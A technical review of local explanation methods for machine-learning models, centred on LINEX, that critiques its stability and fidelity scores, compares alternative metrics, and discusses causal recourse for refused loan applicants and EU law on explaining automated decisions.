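The LINEX theorem explains only part of the improvement. For independent features and an odd number of environments, LINEX should return the median of the slopes. But when Dhurandhar and colleagues took the median of LIME's attributions over five environments, it was about as stable as the mean, and LINEX kept its advantage. The rest of the improvement may come from chance correlations between features. With ten neighbours, the correlation between two independent features has a standard deviation of about one third.

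### Results with realistic neighbours

The table shows each competitor's score, followed by the LINEX score for the same neighbours.

| Data and competitor | Infidelity | Generalized infidelity | Coefficient inconsistency | Unidirectionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, MeLIME | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.049 → 0.029 | 0.219 → 0.024 | 0.629 → 0.744 |
| Iris, MAPLE | 0.009 → 0.013 | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.261 → 0.026 | 0.458 → 0.694 |
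| Medical survey, MAPLE | 0.063 → 0.098 | 0.067 → 0.094 | 0.007 → 0.007 | 0.957 → 0.950 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MeLIME | 0.001 → 0.100 | 0.277 → 0.304 | 0.007 → 0.002 | 0.769 → 0.780 |
| CIFAR10, MeLIME | 0.100 → 0.090 | 0.412 → 0.279 | 0.014 → 0.006 | 0.546 → 0.679 |
| Film reviews, MeLIME | 0.029 → 0.053 | 0.391 → 0.361 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

LINEX did better on all four scores for the CIFAR10 photographs. On the medical survey, it lost fidelity without becoming more stable. The survey is the data set most like a loan form, since all its features are categories that describe a person.

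The largest loss was on the clothing images, where the LINEX surrogate missed the network's probability by an average of ten percentage points for the image it explained. Dhurandhar and colleagues suspect that MeLIME overfits, because its lead is much smaller when the surrogates predict the network's outputs for similar images. MeLIME still leads on those images, but both surrogates are off by almost 30 percentage points.

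They also found that LINEX had low infidelity for trousers, which are mostly plain, and high infidelity for shirts, which come in many designs. They regard the designs as superfluous for recognising a shirt, which is true for a person. But if the network responds to stripes, an explanation without them leaves out part of what the network does.

### Whether stability has to cost fidelity

A wider kernel often makes explanations more stable but less faithful, because the surrogate averages over a larger region. *S-LIME* cites earlier work on this trade-off. In the LINEX experiments, stability improved or stayed about the same as the kernel widened, while infidelity generally rose and then levelled off. *OptiLIME* (2020) notes a similar drawback to replacing random neighbours with clusters of real records. The explanation no longer varies between runs, but it may approximate the model badly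 where records are scarce.

Stability and fidelity can also improve together. GLIME is more stable than LIME on photographs, and it had a higher local $R^2$ at every kernel width Tan and colleagues tried.

Making explanations more stable can raise or lower their fidelity, depending on where the instability comes from. Removing sampling noise makes the surrogate more accurate. But when the model's own slope changes between similar people, an explanation that smooths out the change must be wrong about some of them. LINEX reduces both kinds of instability, which may be why its fidelity rose on some data sets and fell on others.

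### Removing the highlighted pixels

Dhurandhar and colleagues examined the clothing images further because LINEX's infidelity was worst on them. They changed the highest-attribution pixels to the background value and ran the network on the altered images. Removing LINEX's top pixels changed the predicted probability much more than removing MeLIME's, and changed the predicted class more often.

This test favours any method that highlights the garment, because setting a background pixel to the background value changes nothing. For one sandal, LINEX's attributions had a correlation of 0.96 with the image itself, compared with 0.30 for MeLIME's. Erasing pixels in order of brightness would also remove the garment first, without querying the network. Dhurandhar and colleagues did not include this baseline, so the test cannot show how much of LINEX's advantage comes from information about the network.

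Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested six images near the boundary between two classes by removing the 15 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest. Removing MeLIME's pixels changed all six decisions, three of them from sneaker to sandal, while removing LINEX's changed none. They call such cases rare. But the model's output often bends sharply near a boundary, and LINEX is designed to leave out or shrink features there, which may include those that could change a borderline decision.

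### Judging explanations by how sensible they look

Dhurandhar and colleagues also worked with a large financial institution whose model flags fraudulent invoices with about 91 per cent accuracy. The institution's experts found that LINEX attributions made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in their signs. For example, LINEX gave a country perception index a negative coefficient for most invoices, which is correct because a low value on the index means high risk. LIME gave it a positive coefficient for many invoices.

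The paper gives no such count for LIME, so the size of LINEX's advantage is unknown. It also doesn't mention blinding, and experts who knew which method they were judging may have favored LINEX. Even with a count for LIME and blinded experts, the test would measure agreement with the experts' beliefs, so if the model had learned something odd about an invoice, a faithful explanation would have looked wrong to them.

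Other studies show why such judgements are weak evidence. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), when the model was wrong, people tended to be more confident in it the more explanation they saw. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of image classifiers with records of where people looked. On one of the two measures, a dummy explanation that always highlighted the centre matched people's gaze better than five of seven real methods.

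For the film reviews, Dhurandhar and colleagues point to the words that LINEX ranks first, such as "masterpiece", where MeLIME ranked "kind" first. They could have checked these attributions directly, because naive Bayes in its usual form for text adds up a learned weight for every word, and anyone with access to the model can look up those weights. Some of the LINEX attributions look less sensible further down the list. For "an ugly, pointless, stupid movie", LINEX gave "stupid" 0.446 and "an" 0.350, while MeLIME gave them 0.543 and 0.276.

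### What the scores reward

Halving all attributions halves coefficient inconsistency. If the two applicants' slopes shrink from 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.015 and 0.025, the difference between them falls from 0.02 to 0.01, although one slope is still two thirds larger than the other. LINEX reports the smaller of two slopes, so part of its gain on this score comes just from having smaller attributions. Dividing the difference by the total size of the attributions would correct for this.

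An explanation with no attributions has a coefficient inconsistency of zero, the best possible value. If the surrogate may include a constant, it can also have zero infidelity by returning the model's score for the case being explained. The empty explanation would have high generalized infidelity if similar cases had different scores, but similar flowers in the iris data rarely do.

Class attribution consistency is high if the attributions resemble the inputs, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model returns 1 for everybody, so it ignores all three features of a case with values 3, 2 and 1. Let the neighbours scatter around these values with a variance of 1 in each feature. If the surrogate has no constant, it has to produce the 1 from the features, and least squares gives

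$$w=\frac{x}{1+\lVert x\rVert^2}=\frac{(3,\,2,\,1)}{15}\approx(0.20,\ 0.13,\ 0.07)$$

The attributions are proportional to the input, so their correlation with it is 1. The LINEX algorithm as printed has no constant, which may help explain its high class consistency on the clothing images (0.649, compared with 0.327 for MeLIME) and the similar attributions it gave to "stupid" and "an". The score also depends on units, because recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres makes that feature's average ten times larger.

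The reported unidirectionality for the medical survey does not fit the formula if a zero attribution counts as having no sign. Each explanation uses at most five of the 32 features, so at least 27 attributions are zero every time. Unidirectionality could then be at most

$$\frac{5}{32}\approx0.16$$

but the reported values are about 0.98. The film reviews have the same problem, since their vocabulary is large and the reported values are 0.999 and 1.000.

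Dhurandhar and colleagues don't explain how they counted zeros, which anyone comparing new results with theirs needs to know. They may have counted only the features in use, treated zero as its own sign, or treated it as positive. If zeros count as agreement, a method could raise its score simply by deleting features. For example, if the same 27 features are always left out, those features alone bring the score to 0.84, and the remaining five would need to average only about 0.87 for the score to reach 0.98.

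### A stability score that follows the model

If the model changes between two inputs, a correct explanation should change too. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore proposed Local Surrogate Stability. It draws a straight line through each of two nearby inputs, using the model's output and the explanation's slopes, and compares the two lines at the midpoint. With explanations $s_0$ and $s_1$ of inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, the gap is

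$$D=\Bigl|\tfrac12(s_0+s_1)^{\top}(x_1-x_0)-\bigl(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

The score is the largest ratio of $D$ to the distance between the inputs, over many nearby inputs, and lower is better. A pair of explanations therefore scores well if their average slope predicts how much the model's output changes.

Suppose a smooth loan model gives a score of 0.42 to one applicant and 0.50 to another who earns €2,000 more. The model's true slope is 0.03 per thousand euros of income for the first applicant and 0.05 for the second.

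| Slopes in the two explanations | Coefficient inconsistency | Local Surrogate Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.14 and −0.06 | 0.20 | 0 |

The empty explanations in the top row do best on coefficient inconsistency and worst on the new score. The bottom row gets a perfect result on the new score even though the two applicants receive opposite advice, because the score does not check signs directly. Comparing each applicant with many others makes this unlikely in practice.

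Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the idea on 50 photographs. A nearly constant dummy explanation got a perfect 0.00 on an older stability score but 3.70 on the new one, the worst result. Plain gradients scored 0.64 on the older measure and 0.00 on the new one. The new score ranked the seven real methods in the same order as a measure of the surrogate's prediction error, so it seems to measure mainly local fidelity.

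Local Surrogate Stability may also fail to distinguish between good methods. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) used both scores to evaluate explanations of a classifier for Mexican buildings. Six of the seven methods had a Local Surrogate Stability of about 0.002, while their values on the older score ranged from 1.76 to 13.51. Neither study included LINEX.

### Testing whether the top features predict the decision

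AXE, a scoring method from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), uses only the ranking of the features, so shrinking all attributions equally doesn't change the score. If an explanation ranks salary first for an applicant, AXE finds the real applicants with the closest salaries and predicts the model's decision about her from its decisions about them. An explanation method's score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is correct.

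Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, set out the principles behind AXE. One is that a measure should not always rate an explanation better for staying the same when the input changes. Coefficient inconsistency breaks this principle. Another is that an explanation's quality should depend on the model, but class attribution consistency compares attributions with the average input, which is the same for every model trained on the data.

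Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to deceive explainers. These models decide by race or gender alone for real people, but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. The researchers compared explanations that name the true feature with explanations that name the harmless one. For a German credit model built to fool LIME, AXE gave the true explanations 1.00 and the false ones 0.68. The true explanations scored higher on AXE in all ten tests. A score based on how much the output changes when the top features change failed in three of the tests, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed in seven.

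When LINEX uses random noise, it would probably fail to detect this kind of deception. Both of its environments would contain artificial inputs, and the harmless feature could have a steady slope in both. LINEX would then report the feature as stable.

AXE ignores whether a feature's attribution is positive or negative, so it cannot detect contradictory advice, the problem LINEX is meant to solve. It also cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from a duplicate that always has the same value. AXE had a perfect record in the deception tests, but these were a simple case, because one feature determined every decision and Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations themselves.

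### Attributions that follow the output

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, study what they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation depends too much on the model's output and too little on how the model produced it. They combine two quantities:

$$\text{inversion}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

$R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature changes. $F$ is high if the features with large attributions also have large effects on the output. For LIME applied to a random forest on artificial data, $R$ was 0.084 and $F$ was 0.703, so inversion was 0.218. After the model was trained, replacing an irrelevant feature with a noisy copy of the target value raised inversion to 0.399.

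Their remedy resembles LINEX in shrinking unstable attributions. It changes each feature slightly, without changing the prediction, and measures the average change $\delta$ in its attribution $a$. The new attribution is

$$\tilde a=\frac{a}{1+\lambda\delta}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Unlike LINEX, this never sets an attribution exactly to zero. In the same example, inversion fell from 0.218 to 0.101 without the copied feature and from 0.399 to 0.298 with it. The attributions also matched the features that truly mattered slightly better.

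However, the inversion score can penalise correct explanations. For example, a model that returns $x^2$ has slope $2x$. When $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises from 1 to 1.21 and the correct slope from 2 to 2.2. Because the attribution and the output rise together, $R$ is high. The printed formula for $F$ also counts negative attributions against an explanation. If two features have equally large effects in opposite directions and the explanation gives them 0.5 and −0.5, $F$ is zero. A lower inversion score is therefore not enough to show that shrinking unstable attributions makes explanations more faithful.

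### Missing comparisons

No one appears to have published an independent test of LINEX. Dhurandhar and colleagues did not compare it with any graph-based method, and the experiments on CALIME and Causal SHAP did not include LINEX.

Comparing LINEX with a graph-based method on coefficient inconsistency would be unfair, because their attributions measure different things. For the lender's model that returns salary, LINEX gives every applicant slopes of 0 for education and 1 for salary, so its inconsistency is zero. Causal Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.6 for an applicant one unit above average on both features, and 0.44 and 0.66 for one who is 1.1 units above. Both explanations are correct, but their inconsistency is 0.10 because Shapley values grow with the distance from the average. A fairer test would ask people a question, such as which entry on the form caused a refusal, and count how often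 each method led them to the right answer.

### What users say about stability

Dhurandhar and colleagues also cite the survey by Liao and colleagues as evidence that stability is a key factor when people assess what a model can do. In that survey, stability ranked only fifth of the twelve qualities for this purpose, scoring 4.06 out of 5. Experts valued it more for improving a model, where it ranked second at 4.27, behind faithfulness at 4.61. The participants gave opinions about imagined situations and did not use stable or unstable explanations, so the survey cannot show whether stability leads to better decisions.

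*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) showed experts in learning science two explanations of the same student's predicted performance, either from two accurate models or from two human teaching assistants. When the explanations differed considerably, the experts trusted fewer of the models, but their trust in the teaching assistants stayed the same. This suggests that people are less forgiving of contradictions between machines, although the study tested two models explaining one student rather than one model explaining two similar students.

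The experts also chose which of the student's problems to address. In the case with very different explanations, one source's reasons were easier to act on. When these came from a teaching assistant, 11 of the 15 experts chose at least one of them.

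## What helps a person who wants a different decision

The refused applicant has a score of 0.42 and needs 0.50. A change she could make that would get her the loan is called recourse. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend LINEX especially for recourse, and they use unidirectionality to measure how well an explanation suits it. Researchers who study recourse itself often ask for causal knowledge instead, because a person who follows advice changes her actual circumstances, not only the entries on her form.

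### Stable signs and cautious sizes

LINEX drops features whose slopes disagree in sign, so that similar people do not get opposite advice. When the slopes agree in sign, it reports the smaller one. Suppose the applicant's score rises with salary in both environments, by 0.02 per thousand euros in one and 0.04 in the other, and she needs another 0.08. The average slope, 0.03, suggests a raise of about €2,700, while LINEX's slope of 0.02 suggests €4,000. If the lower slope is right, a raise of €2,700 takes her score only to about 0.47, and the bank refuses her again, perhaps after she has changed jobs to earn the money. If the higher slope is right, €2,000 would have been enough, and LINEX's figure is twice that. A cautious attribution therefore protects her from a second refusal, but it may also make her give up on a goal she could have reached.

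Dhurandhar and colleagues call unidirectionality "somewhat of a necessity" for recourse and add that it may not be sufficient. A feature can have a perfectly stable sign and still be useless to a person who wants a different decision. She cannot change her age, and if the slope of salary were 0.001 per thousand euros, she would need to earn €80,000 more to change the decision.

### What an action sets in motion

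Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, start from the view that recommendations must account for how features cause one another. For example, a raise usually increases a person's savings as well as their income.

Suppose a model's score is half of income plus half of savings, both in rescaled units, and each extra unit of income adds 0.6 units to savings. A linear surrogate, including the one from LINEX, gives income a slope of 0.5. If the applicant actually raises her income by one unit, her score rises by

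$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.6=0.8$$

An applicant who needs 0.2 more has to raise her income by only 0.25 units, once she has had time to save. She would conclude from the slope that she needs to raise it by 0.4 units.

The slope can also lead her to choose the wrong action. Suppose raising income by one unit takes her 1.4 times as much effort as raising savings by one unit. The slopes favor saving, which brings 0.5 per unit of effort, compared with 0.36 for income. Once income's effect on savings is included, income brings 0.57 and is the better choice.

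In this example the slope happens to understate her gain from a higher income. If the formula used years in the current job instead of savings, she might be able to earn one more unit only by changing employers, which would lower that feature by 1.4 units. Her score would then change by 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The slope of income would still be 0.5 in every environment and for every applicant, so an explanation with perfect unidirectionality would lead her to lower her score.

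A graph-based attribution doesn't automatically give the right number either. In the income and savings example, the credit that each method gives per unit of income above the average is as follows:

| Method | Credit per unit of income |
|---|---|
| LIME or LINEX | 0.5 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.65 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8 |
| Actual effect of earning one more unit | 0.8 |

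Causal Shapley values give 0.65 because in half of the orders the method sets savings before income, so income can no longer act through savings. That may be a fair way to divide credit for a past decision, but it does not predict what happens after a raise. Predicting that requires calculating the effect of the particular action.

This calculation needs much less than a full causal graph. The applicant may know that she would save part of any raise, and if she or her adviser can query the model, they can submit the application she expects to have in a year, with both income and savings changed. But her expectation may be wrong, and so may a bank's estimate from its records. If income and savings go together only because thrifty parents taught some people both to work hard and to save, a raise adds nothing to her savings. Raising her income by 0.25 units then adds 0.125 to her score instead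 of the predicted 0.2, and the bank refuses her again. In that case, the model's slope for income alone would have given her a more accurate prediction than one that assumed a raise would increase her savings.

### Acting on imperfect causal knowledge

Karimi and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, the formulas that determine each feature from its causes. A causal graph shows that income affects savings, but not how one person's savings would change if their income changed.

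Records and experiments may not show how a raise would change one person's score. Suppose income and savings are each coded as 0 or 1, the score is their average, and half of the people at each income level have high savings. A raise from low to high income might leave everyone's savings unchanged, or it might switch high savings to low and low savings to high. The records would be the same in both cases, and even an experiment that gave raises to random people would find high savings in half of them either way. But a low earner with high savings, who scores 0.5, would rise to 1 in the first case and stay at 0.5 in the second.

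Since a guarantee is impossible, Karimi and colleagues look for actions that succeed with high probability. They propose two methods that can work from a causal graph without the equations.

Their first method assumes that each feature equals some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. The noise stands for whatever is peculiar to the person, such as being careful with money, and stays the same when she acts. Many functions fit the records about equally well, so the method weighs them by how plausible the data make them and averages over their predictions. Suppose the data put the effect of income on savings at 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A raise of 0.25 units, the exact answer if the effect is 0.6, then has only an even chance of lifting the score by 0.2. For a 95 per cent chance, she needs an effect as low as 0.27 to be enough, which means a raise of

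$$\frac{0.2}{0.5\,(1+0.27)}\approx 0.31$$

units. This is a little more than the best estimate but still less than the 0.4 units implied by the slope.

The second method makes no assumption about the equations and estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to the applicant. In the example with two worlds, it would estimate that half of the people who get a raise end up with high savings, which is true in both. The low earner with high savings would learn that a raise has an even chance of bringing her score to 1. The first method assumes that noise is simply added on, which rules out the second world, where savers become spenders. Its prediction would therefore be more definite, but correct only in the first world.

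According to Karimi and colleagues, both methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that treat one estimated set of equations as certain. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, reports that these experiments used synthetic data, where the experimenters know the true equations and can check whether each recommendation works. The survey also notes that older methods looked for the nearest input with a different decision, whereas these look for the action that is easiest for the individual. A bank could estimate how hard an action is on average, but only the applicant knows whether a second job or a year of saving would be harder for her.

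The remaining weakness is that averaging over functions does not correct errors in the graph. If the arrow between income and savings points the wrong way, every function in the average has the same mistake.

### When similar people need opposite advice

Even perfect knowledge of the model and of the world would not always make stable advice possible. Suppose a bank's model gives its lowest scores to five-year loans. Shorter loans do better because the bank gets its money back sooner, and longer ones because the instalments are smaller. For a loan of $t$ years, the score is

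$$f(t)=0.42+0.02\,(t-5)^2$$

The bank approves loans of three years or less and of seven years or more. Applicants can shorten or lengthen the term they request by up to three years. The term is only an entry on the form, so changing it has no side effects.

| Years requested | Score | Shorten by | Lengthen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.465 | 0.5 | Out of reach |
| 4.5 | 0.425 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 2 | 2 |
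| 5.5 | 0.425 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.465 | Out of reach | 0.5 |

The attribution has to be negative ("shorter") for the person at 3.5 years and positive ("longer") for the person at 6.5. If it changes continuously between them, it is zero at some length, and an applicant who asks for that length gets no direction, although at least one would work. To help everyone, the advice has to jump from "shorter" to "longer" at some point, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of that point correctly receive opposite advice.

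*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within a person's reach would give her the improvement she wants, the attributions point towards such a change. This requirement is lenient, because the attributions may have any length, may point towards any one of several such changes, and may be anything at all when there are none. A method is robust if its attributions are a continuous function of the input. For any distance $\delta$ that a person can move and any improvement she wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

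The proof uses a model like the one for loan lengths, whose scores are low and flat in the middle and high on both sides. The proof also covers counterfactual explanations, which give an alternative input with a better result, because the difference between the two inputs is itself a list of signed numbers.

LINEX's explanations are continuous, at least in the setting of its own theorem. With unlimited neighbours, the slope in each environment changes gradually as the applicant's features do. Given two slopes, LINEX returns the median of those slopes and zero, which also changes gradually. So for some models, LINEX must leave somebody without usable advice.

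The person who asks for a five-year loan is such a case. Neighbours scattered evenly around five years give slopes near zero, and if the slopes from the two environments happen to differ in sign, LINEX drops the length of the loan from its explanation. She would then not learn that a loan two years shorter or longer would be approved. The earlier salary table also led to a zero, but there none of the five scores reached 0.50, so no salary between €28,000 and €32,000 would have helped. A zero from LINEX can therefore mean that a change in either direction would help or that no change would, and the applicant cannot tell which.

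Fokkema and colleagues also show the problem in images. Their example is based on the Dutch railways' repeated rejection of van Erven's profile picture for a transport card. Their simplified program accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. They tested LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on 53 grey-scale icons. For one rejected picture, each method gave every pixel the same value, which suggests brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly. That wouldn't change the contrast, so the picture would still be rejected, although darkening only the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

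### What the theorem assumes and how to avoid it

The theorem assumes that the person's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that some improvement she does not already have would satisfy her, and that the inputs can vary along a line longer than $\delta$. These conditions are mild, but they guarantee only that the conflict arises for some model, not for every model. A linear model with a fixed approval threshold has no conflict, because the same direction of change works for everybody.

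Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, since adding one squared feature to a linear model can produce it. They do not count how many applicants it would affect in a real model. For people who can change only one feature, they give an exact criterion for when the conflict arises, which depends on what changes those people can make. If applicants could change the length of the loan by only 1.8 years, those with loans of up to 4.8 years could get approval by shortening them, and those with loans of 5.2 years or more could get it by lengthening them. Nobody in between could get approval, so the attributions could pass through zero there without misleading anyone who could.

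Having a causal graph does not necessarily solve this problem. Fokkema and colleagues account for causal links by restricting which changes a person can make, and they expect their result to hold for many causal models, though not all.

Restricting the model can avoid the conflict. If every weighted average of two acceptable applications is also acceptable (the accepted set is convex), the nearest acceptable application changes gradually as the applicant's details change, and advice to move towards it is useful and continuous. The loan model does not meet this condition because it accepts three years and seven years but not their average, five. Fokkema and colleagues consider the restriction too severe for practical use.

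Another option is to explain the model in terms of different features. The loan score is linear in the squared distance from five years, though not in the number of years itself, so "move further away from five years" is correct advice for everyone. This works only if someone finds suitable features and applicants understand them.

The most practical remedy is to offer several options. The applicant at 4.5 years would learn that she could shorten the loan by 1.5 years or lengthen it by 2.5, and the one at 5.5 years that she could shorten it by 2.5 years or lengthen it by 1.5. These lists are much more alike than two single recommendations would be. An option can still appear or disappear at the limit of what a person can manage, as lengthening does between 3.5 and 4.5 years, but similar applicants no longer get opposite advice. A list also lets the applicant choose what suits her circumstances,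 for example if she cannot afford the higher instalments of a short loan.

Where none of this is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because advice about recourse exists to help the person change the decision. They also warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. The points where advice jumps may take up no space, as with five years here, but everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour with very different advice. This conflicts with the claim that unidirectionality is nearly a necessity for recourse. Removing a feature whose sign flips spares people bad advice if the flip comes from chance in LIME's sampling of neighbours, but it hides useful advice if the model really does offer two ways to change the decision.

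An adviser who can query the model can find out which of the two it is. If LINEX drops a feature that the applicant could change, the adviser can try a few values further out in each direction, up to the limit of what the applicant could manage. This will often show whether a change in either direction leads to approval. For the five-year loan, trying three and seven years would be enough.

### What the law asks for

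European law entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision but not to a recommendation on how to change it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling in Case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm behind such a check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and a firm that invokes trade secrets must show the information to an authority or court, which decides what she may see. Where other EU law does not already provide such a right, the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements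 of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained that the article has no practical effect until those rules apply, in a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Even after that date, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only once their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

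The Court comes closest to recourse when it suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by querying the model directly, whereas a customer given a list of attributions would have to estimate it from slopes that may not hold for changes that large. But the answer only covers changes to the data the model receives, which can differ from the changes she would need to make in her life. In the income and savings example, a bank could truthfully say that 0.4 more units of income would have led to approval, although earning 0.25 more would be enough in practice.

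Consumer advocates put more weight on contesting a decision than on earning a better one. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the Court's reasoning should also guide how companies apply Article 86. It also argues that an explanation must let people recognise errors, discrimination and breaches of the Act so that they can complain. An applicant whose salary the bank entered wrongly needs that kind of explanation, because she has to get the figure corrected rather than earn more.
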